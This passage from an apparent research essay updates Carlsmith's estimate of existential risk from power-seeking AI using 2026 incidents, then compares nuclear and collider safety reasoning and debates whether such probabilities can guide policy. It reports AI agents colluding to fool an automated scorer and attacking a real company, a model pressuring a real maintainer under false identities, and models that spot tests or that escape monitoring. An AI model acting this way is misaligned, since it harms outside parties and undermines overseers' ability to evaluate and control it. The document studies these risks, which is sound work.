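| Serious harm | Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | Conjectural |
| Takeover | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Conjectural |
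| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Conjectural, and partly a value judgement |

Each figure assumes that all the steps above it have come true. The 40% for takeover, for instance, is the chance that people lose control completely once AI systems have already done damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%.

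Carlsmith was inclined to add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the six steps, and in May 2022 raised the total to more than 10%. Low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood.

### Capability and incentives

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured one dangerous ability, breaking into computer networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. No model had beaten AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network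 until April of that year.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reported that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". But the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A company therefore can't use the result to judge how likely the public version is to get past the company's defences.

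These limits matter less for Carlsmith's argument, because its feasibility premise only requires that such systems become possible by 2070, and hacking is one of the abilities Carlsmith lists. But the test has no bearing on the difficulty premise, because the models that broke in were following AISI's instructions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees to assess how fast capabilities are growing. It concluded that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other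 companies' models. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Even the low end of that range supports the claim about incentives. Carlsmith's main doubt about that claim was that AI able to plan might be less useful than expected, with narrow specialised tools handling most tasks instead. A company whose AI systems speed up its own research has an obvious reason to build better ones. METR's result also suggests that people will have less time to correct mistakes, but it doesn't show that the models would try to gain power.

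If feasibility and incentives are both now certain enough to round up to 100%, the total rises from 5.1% to 9.9%. Further capability tests can raise it more only if they change the estimate for a later step. They might do so indirectly, because Carlsmith's 40% for difficulty allowed for the possibility that researchers would have fifty years to make progress, and they may have far fewer.

### Whether models act against their developers' wishes

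Some of the strongest evidence on difficulty comes from the swarm of OpenAI agents that Amodei cited when calling for slower progress. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the first agent to post had concluded that its task had no legitimate solution. Within hours the group had a general way to cheat, but the agents wrongly expected the automatic scorer to fail them if it detected the cheating. The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Some disguised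 their actions, and some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others.

The episode illustrates Carlsmith's basic mechanism well. The agents' goal was only to pass a test, yet some went after credentials and shared computing infrastructure because these would help them pass. The episode also shows how badly a developer can lose track of its systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

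It is weaker evidence about the later steps. The agents seemed motivated to deceive the scorer but rarely to deceive people, and nothing in Greenblatt's account suggests that they wanted lasting power. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model, whereas Carlsmith's argument concerns systems in use. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most apparently took no part. But the investigators studied only one week, and OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

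AISI had a similar problem that month. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and reported in August that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to the company's model Claude Mythos 5, which attempted 43 in total. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

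AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their safeguards. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI also had not told them to stay off the internet. A possible innocent explanation is that the model thought the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise. Its written reasoning did describe the people it attacked as "personas".

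Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the task just before the attack, with a simulated internet, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it attacked in every run, even with sixteen edits. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

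This makes an honest mistake a poor explanation. But a clear prohibition stopped most of the attacks, so the model was not completely beyond control. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in something like motivated reasoning, probably because its training favoured finishing tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was unusual.

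| Model | Developer | Runs in which it attempted to deliver the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The low figures are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because of practical obstacles, so its 0% may reflect a lack of ability. The newer Anthropic models usually gave better reasons, such as the attack being harmful or outside the task. But they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment (whether they reliably act as intended) than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs the model concluded that the results it was receiving were fabricated,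 and it might act differently on a real network.

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 also matters for the waiting rule. If it reflects better alignment, researchers can sometimes fix a serious fault between versions, and a delay could achieve a lot. If the newer model has only become better at recognising tests, the danger may not have fallen, and a regulator who relied on the test would approve a launch too early.

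### How much weight the incidents deserve

It is easy to read too much into vivid incidents. AISI urged readers to interpret its incident "with caution and nuance", The Record reported. All these cases came from cybersecurity exercises, in which developers ask models to attack systems and usually turn off the safeguards. Järviniemi and colleagues give no evidence about how far their findings extend to other kinds of work.

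Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a much larger search, of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own tests and training. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found only four incidents in which Claude had entered real outside systems, all four already known to Anthropic, and nothing else as serious. That is about one incident per 2.3 million reviewed transcripts, compared with roughly one in five of Mythos 5's runs in the AISI exercise.

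The two rates differ so much because they describe different situations. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Presumably few of the other transcripts combined a hard hacking task with access to real targets. A low rate across all the transcripts is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about the long, difficult, unsupervised tasks that companies increasingly want agents to do.

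The scan may also have missed incidents. An earlier search overlooked one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made them look acceptable.

Bayes' rule can put this disagreement into numbers. It multiplies the prior odds of a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Carlsmith's 40% probability that alignment is hard equals odds of 2 to 3. If incidents like these are three times as likely when alignment is hard, the odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. The table shows the effect on the total, with feasibility and incentives taken as certain and the last three steps unchanged.

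| How much likelier the incidents are if alignment is hard | Difficulty | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 40% | 9.9% |
| 1.5 times | 50% | 12% |
| 3 times | 67% | 16% |
| 10 times | 87% | 21% |
| Decisive proof | 100% | 25% |

People who think the incidents are given too much weight are in effect choosing a ratio close to one. With so many agents running, a few alarming episodes would be discovered even if alignment were fairly easy. A ratio of three seems about right, because the behaviour appeared in models from two companies and persisted when the innocent explanation no longer fitted. This is a judgement, and someone could reasonably choose half or double that.

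Applying the ratio again for every incident would be a mistake. Four independent pieces of evidence at three to one would raise the probability of difficulty from 40% to 98%, but these incidents are far from independent, since they happened in similar exercises and probably have similar causes.

The incidents' effect on the estimated chance of serious harm is less clear. Carlsmith put that chance at 65%, leaving a 35% chance of avoiding it, partly because he expected smaller failures to occur first and people to respond to them. The 2026 incidents are such failures, and they have prompted some response, such as AISI no longer giving models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. The 65% should fall if the response works and rise if similar failures continue anyway. Evidence that alignment is hard is not by itself a reason to raise the estimate, because Carlsmith already assumed this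 when he made it.

### What still depends on conjecture

The evidence of 2026 roughly triples Carlsmith's original total, from 5% to 16%. With the difficulty step at 67%, the total is about 41% multiplied by the probability of takeover, so lowering that probability alone could reverse the increase.

| Probability of takeover, given serious harm | Total risk by 2070 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
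| 5% | 2% | 0.05% |
| 9% | 4% | 0.09% |
| 40% | 16% | 0.41% |
| 80% | 33% | 0.91% |

At Ord's background risk of 0.09% a year, the level rule would allow development only if the probability of takeover is below about 9%. None of the four investigations measured that probability. They can show that a model can break into a network or will act against instructions, but not how often an attempt to disempower humanity would succeed or whether people could later reverse the outcome.

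The most relevant evidence comes from an earlier METR study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary of the study, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR thought the agents could plausibly start small operations outside their developers' control, but could not protect those operations well against a determined effort to shut them down.

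That is a good reason to doubt that those systems could have taken over. It is much weaker evidence against a takeover by 2070, when AI could be far more capable and far more deeply embedded in the economy. The step also assumes that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, so the first countermeasures must have failed. People will tend to choose a lower figure if they start from today's agents than if they start from that damaged world.

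Tests can't really settle the last step. Barnett, who thinks an AI civilisation might be worth as much as a human one, could accept every earlier step and still give this one a probability well below 95%.

### Whether multiplying gives too low an answer

Some critics think the whole method biases the estimate downwards. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses three ways it could happen.

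People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, and modest caution at every step can produce a very large error in the final estimate. If six steps each have a true probability of 98%, their combined probability is 89%. Someone who cautiously puts each step at 80% gets 26%.

People estimating the probability of each step may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy to control, and that difficulty, serious harm and takeover each have a 90% probability in the hard world and 10% in the easy one. Each step then has an average probability of 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because if the first step happens, we are probably in the hard world. The probabilities should therefore rise from 50% for the first step to 82% for the second and 89% for the third. Carlsmith's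 figures rise from 40% to 65% and then drop back to 40%. The drop may be right, since complete disempowerment is far more extreme than a trillion dollars of damage, but a critic would question that last figure first.

Catastrophe might happen even if one of the steps in Carlsmith's argument is false. For example, a developer might accidentally release a dangerous system that it didn't find attractive to use. Carlsmith accepts this and treats the product of the steps' probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. That figure also leaves out other dangers, such as people using obedient AI to seize power or make weapons.

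As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps instead of six and got almost the same answer: 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6%. This is only mildly reassuring because, as Carlsmith admits, someone used to the six-step version is likely to reproduce its total. Developments in the first two steps, feasibility and incentives, are more informative. Carlsmith gave them together a 52% chance of coming true by 2070, and both already look nearly settled, more than four decades early. The timing suggests that the estimate was too cautious, though it is no surprise when an event with a 52% chance happens.

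A good reply to the critics is that a single overall guess can hide the same steps, and if a catastrophe does require several things to go wrong, someone who ignores this will overestimate the risk. The dispute also matters less as evidence accumulates. Once two steps are close to certain, only four guesses are left to multiply, and people who disagree about the total can argue directly about takeover.

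### Whether decisive evidence would come in time

Geoffrey Irving, who put the danger at roughly 50%, argues that if development continues until the evidence is decisive, that evidence may arrive too late to use. This is almost true by definition for the takeover step, because nothing could conclusively prove that an AI system can permanently disempower humanity until one had done it.

Weaker evidence should come earlier, but it may be misleading. Carlsmith shares Kokotajlo's worry that a system with the wrong aims might behave well until seizing power was worth the risk. Its good behaviour would then be little evidence of its aims. Such a system would have to know when people were testing it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this kind of awareness among the preconditions for catastrophe, and AISI's results show that some models now have a good deal of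 it. Suspecting a test is very different from plotting a takeover, but it does make the tests less useful.

Evidence can also take time to reach anyone able to act on it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months later. If progress has doubled in speed, developers made as much progress in that time as they used to make in more than seven months.

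A rough calculation shows how reliable the warnings would need to be. Suppose the total risk by 2070 is 16%, and that decisive evidence always leads to a fully effective halt if it arrives in time. To reduce the risk to Ord's background level, the evidence would have to arrive in time in about three-quarters of the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe. If some halts failed, it would have to arrive in time more often.

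Taken alone, Irving's argument would justify halting any technology whose worst dangers nobody had yet seen, and no reassuring evidence could count against it. The incidents of 2026 are also a partial counterexample. Mythos 5 did use false identities against a real person, but the OpenAI agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In both cases investigators could read the models' written reasoning, and the failures were found while the damage was still far from catastrophic, so people are clearly getting evidence about difficulty while they can still use it.

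Evidence about takeover may not arrive in time, so a threshold for halting development would have to rest on things researchers can observe earlier. One is whether a model behaves the same way when it can't tell a test from real work. AISI could not establish that for the newest models it examined.

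## How earlier projects judged a small chance of catastrophe

Irving worries that conclusive evidence about AI may arrive too late to use. This problem was even worse for the first atomic bomb, because if the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, a test would have killed everyone. The physicists had to rely on calculation, as did their successors when critics feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Both groups mostly tried to show that there was no danger at all, and neither seems to have asked whether the danger was comparable to humanity's other existential risks.

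### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to work on bomb designs for what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction spreading. There was a similar worry about hydrogen in seawater. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton.

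Hans Bethe, who later ran the project's theoretical division, told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he did some calculations and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed, and Emil Konopinski then did much more careful work. Shortly before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said he was completely certain by then that it would not, and worried only that a part he had helped design might fail.

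Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the detailed argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the test. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Most of the energy is lost when fast-moving electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they chose the most dangerous assumption, for instance that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided hard enough. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the most dangerous one. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken at least a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb.

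Bethe (1946) gave a simpler check in an article for the public. The air around a bomb reaches roughly a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million. Stars contain plenty of the elements found in air and water, and if these reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because the temperature inside a star is a theoretical estimate. He also insisted on a new analysis before anyone tested an improved type of bomb.

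The 1946 report ends less confidently than it begins. It mentions a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and concludes that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments make further work "highly desirable". Teller had told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to exaggerate how much riskier the first test had been, but his remark suggests that not everyone had shared Bethe's certainty.

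Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously but criticises the conditions in which they checked it. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and they wanted the bomb for their own country, which could have biased them. Ord also points to Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected about five megatons and got three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not contribute. Scientists had spent longer on that yield calculation than on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they understood the reactions involved better.

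Castle Bravo shows that experts can overlook a reaction that turns out to dominate, and the 1946 report could not entirely rule out that kind of mistake. But a threefold error could not have closed a millionfold gap, so Castle Bravo doesn't show that Trinity was a near miss.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Buck, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower.

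There are good reasons to doubt this. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that no such probability had ever existed, because ignition was impossible. The 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss, and nothing in it yields a probability of three in a million or any other figure. Bethe also told Horgan that the idea kept troubling Compton because Compton had never seen Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations.

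Later writers disagree on the number. The lowest figure is Horgan's, one in three million. The highest, three in 100,000, is 90 times as large and comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which calls the story apocryphal.

Even as a legend, Compton's supposed limit is a useful check on the level rule. Before Trinity, nearly all existential risk was natural, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put natural risk at less than one in 870,000 a year. A bomb test with a three-in-a-million chance of ending the world would have carried at least two and a half times a year's background risk, so the level rule would have forbidden it. With Ord's figure of 0.09% a year for present-day background risk, the rule would allow a test 300 times as dangerous as Compton's supposed limit.

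Much of that extra allowance comes from dangers people have created since 1945, including nuclear weapons. Under the level rule, each dangerous technology therefore raises the limit for the next one. The possibility that AI, unlike the bomb, might remove some of those dangers is an argument for the waiting rule, since the level rule only compares the sizes of risks.

### How physicists cleared the colliders

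In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* examined three fears. The collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, destroying everything as the change spread. Or they might produce a "strangelet", a lump of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The reviewers found no reason to delay the collider's start.

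Their case depended heavily on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Many of these collisions are more energetic than anything a collider can produce. If such collisions destroyed planets or stars, astronomers should see the results.

The argument must also account for how fast the collision products move. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates moves fast and may pass straight through. Two beams meeting head-on can leave their products almost at rest, with more time to do damage. One analysis therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, whose slower products would eventually end up inside new stars and destroy them. It used the observed rate of stellar explosions to put the danger from strangelets at less than two in a billion per year of operation.

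Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the reasoning did not account for the fact that only survivors can study their past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues later corrected for the same bias in the fossil record. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate, based on when the Earth formed, was below one in a trillion a year.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised the same fears in 2008, especially about black holes. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) again relied on cosmic rays, some of which collide at higher energies than the LHC produces. A separate analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons not to fear black holes. Any tiny black hole should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that got trapped inside the Earth without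 destroying it. And if black holes were both stable and neutral, any kind that could quickly destroy the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability of catastrophe, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. It argues that such a number means little when the chance that the estimate is wrong is far larger.

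### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. A safety report gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. A reader needs the chance of catastrophe overall, which is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound.

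Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

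The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper faced the scrutiny given to those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet analysis needed around 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

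They divide the possible mistakes into three types. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin badly underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The theory may be right but the model too narrow, as with Castle Bravo. Or the calculation may contain an error, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

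The correction usually raises very low estimates, because almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. It has little effect on moderate ones. Ord and colleagues also note that it lowers extremely high estimates. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone should lower their estimate to about 91% if there is a one-in-ten chance that their argument is flawed and the risk would be 20% in that case.

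They applied the formula to the LHC, supposing that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, that allows a risk of disaster of about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for assuming it was. They wanted further analysis before the machine started.

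This was probably too severe. A flaw in a proof of safety does not make an experiment dangerous, and when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the RHIC argument, the upper limit on the risk went down. The 0.15% is also very hard to judge, because it estimates how likely disaster would be if physicists were wrong in some way they had not thought of. But the main point still holds. Ord and colleagues calculate that even someone who gives their method only a 10% chance of being right should raise a one-in-a-billion estimate about a hundredfold.

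### What the numerical limits were based on

The AI Futures Project cites an aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. At exactly that rate, airlines flying 50 million hours a year would expect one such failure every 20 years. Regulators can check this kind of limit against actual crashes, because a crash kills hundreds of people at most and others can investigate the cause, but nobody could check a limit on human extinction this way.

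Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. The table compares these limits with one year of Ord's background risk.

| Limit | Risk allowed | Compared with a year's background risk of 0.09% |
|---|---|---|
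| Compton's, as Buck reported it | 3 in a million for the project | 1/300 |
| Ord and colleagues' illustration for the LHC | 1.5 in 10 million for the whole experiment | 1/6,000 |
| Aviation, for someone flying non-stop all year | 0.0009% | 1/100 |
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2% for AI development as a whole | 22 times |

Nobody derived any of these figures by matching background risk. Compton could not have done so, since no one had estimated it. In Buck's account, Compton compared the danger with losing the war and thought it "[b]etter to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to gamble with humanity's existence. Aviation limits concern the loss of an aircraft, not existential risk. The LHC figure is based on a number of deaths that Ord and colleagues chose purely as an illustration.

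Aaronson comes closest to the reasoning behind the level rule. He argues that many other things threaten to wipe people out anyway, and that the hope that AI will prevent this is worth a 2% risk. But the 2% is his personal judgement about AI development as a whole, and he did not calculate it from the size of the other dangers. Häggström warns against applying the 2% to each new model separately, because at 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

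The cosmic-ray argument is the only real comparison with a background rate. It resembles the level rule in that a collider adds very little to what nature already does. But it compares collisions of the same kind, which could cause the same catastrophe, and the conclusion is that the danger is close to zero. The level rule would allow a substantial danger because unrelated dangers are just as large. Under that rule, Brookhaven could have run a machine with a 0.09% yearly chance of destroying the Earth, and probably none of the physicists involved would have agreed to that.

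In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the "Compton constant" is the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. It is an estimate of the danger, so someone would still have to decide how high a value to accept. The word "constant" is a little misleading because the chance of losing control of an AI system depends on how people build and supervise it, while physics alone determines whether a given bomb can ignite the air.

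### How far the precedents carry over

Häggström compares Trinity with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged in its technical report that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström finds this eerily similar to the end of the 1946 report, and observes that both projects went ahead anyway.

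The comparison is weaker because the 1946 report came after Trinity, so the project cannot have ignored its call for further work before the test, although Teller's letter suggests that the earlier calculations were less secure. Konopinski and colleagues could also calculate how far the air was from igniting, using assumptions chosen to favour ignition, whereas OpenAI had a judgement about what its model could do, with no comparable margin of safety.

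These precedents carry over poorly to AI, mainly because nuclear theory made predictions about a bomb that nobody had yet exploded, whereas no theory of AI predicts from a system's design and training whether it will try to gain power. Bethe was confident partly because the particles around a bomb have less energy than those physicists already used in the laboratory. He warned against extrapolating to higher energies, where he expected new phenomena. AI developers always have to extrapolate to systems more capable than any they have tested.

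AI also has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence, because there is no long natural record of superintelligences whose effects people could observe. The behavior of older models is the nearest substitute, but it reveals little about a system that could do things they could not.

The estimates also differ in size. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that objections to acting on tiny probabilities, which have some force when the figure is 10⁻⁴⁰, are hardly relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are very far from tiny. It adds that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* also had no large statistical trials to draw on, and that managers often have to act on contested expert judgements.

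The atmosphere did not burn and the colliders did no harm, but this is weak evidence that AI is safe, because if any of these fears had been justified, nobody would be here to record it. The physicists closest to the ignition question also stopped worrying once they had done the calculations, whereas AI researchers have argued for years and their estimates of the risk still range from negligible to near certain.

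The physicists' methods are more useful than their numbers. Wherever Konopinski and colleagues were unsure, they made assumptions that overstated the danger. Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project could have asked one team to make the strongest case against proceeding and another to repeat the analysis independently. Giddings and Mangano showed how separate arguments can back each other up. An AI developer could try to do this by arguing that its system is unable to take over, that it would not try, and that people would stop it if it tried.

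Suppose each of these three arguments has a 10% chance of failing. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if all three fail and negligible otherwise. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000, and the total risk is 0.005%, well below Ord's yearly background risk. But a system that could deceive its testers might make all three fail at once, by hiding its abilities, its aims and its attempts to escape. If the arguments always fail together, the total risk is 0.5%, more than five times the background risk.

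## Whether estimates this uncertain can guide the decision

Forecasters of AI risk have no tested theory behind their figures, unlike the physicists who studied the bomb and the colliders. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on these figures at all. If they are right, nobody can apply the level rule or the waiting rule, since both need an estimate of AI risk.

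### The case against using the figures

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept. In their view, a probability alone is not such a reason. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. Forecasters usually support their estimates with past cases, a theory or a good track record, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has any of these for AI.

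Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk well from past accidents, and the estimate might vary by only 20% depending on which records they use. People have tried to estimate the risk from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, and those are the main uncertainties.

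The risk from asteroids is easier to estimate than most existential risks, because astronomers can combine records with physics. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing power a system would need to match a human brain. Even a sound estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

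Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster who has neither cases nor theory, because ordinary records can't reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and a trillion under another common rule. The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to report the upper end of their range.

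These numbers are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. Even 1,000 is far more than the 38 questions the organisers of the 2022 tournament could score, so the practical conclusion is the same. Forecasters could in principle be tested for exaggeration, but nobody has tested the people who forecast extinction.

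Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as research or as an aid to private decisions. They want governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, because they expect those restrictions to increase existential risk. That last claim is also a comparison of existential risks, and their arguments about missing evidence apply to it too. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends using probabilities for such events, including in policy. Hickman works at Metaculus, a forecasting website.

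### AI as a normal technology

The distrust of the figures goes together with a view of AI as a normal technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transform societies but which people do not treat as a separate species that might take over. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they also reject "fast takeoff", a very rapid rise to superintelligence. They expect people to be better able to prepare for whatever comes next once the changes they foresee have arrived.

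Narayanan (2026) still holds this view, but with a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he says that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves. He takes this possibility seriously but does not worry much about it.

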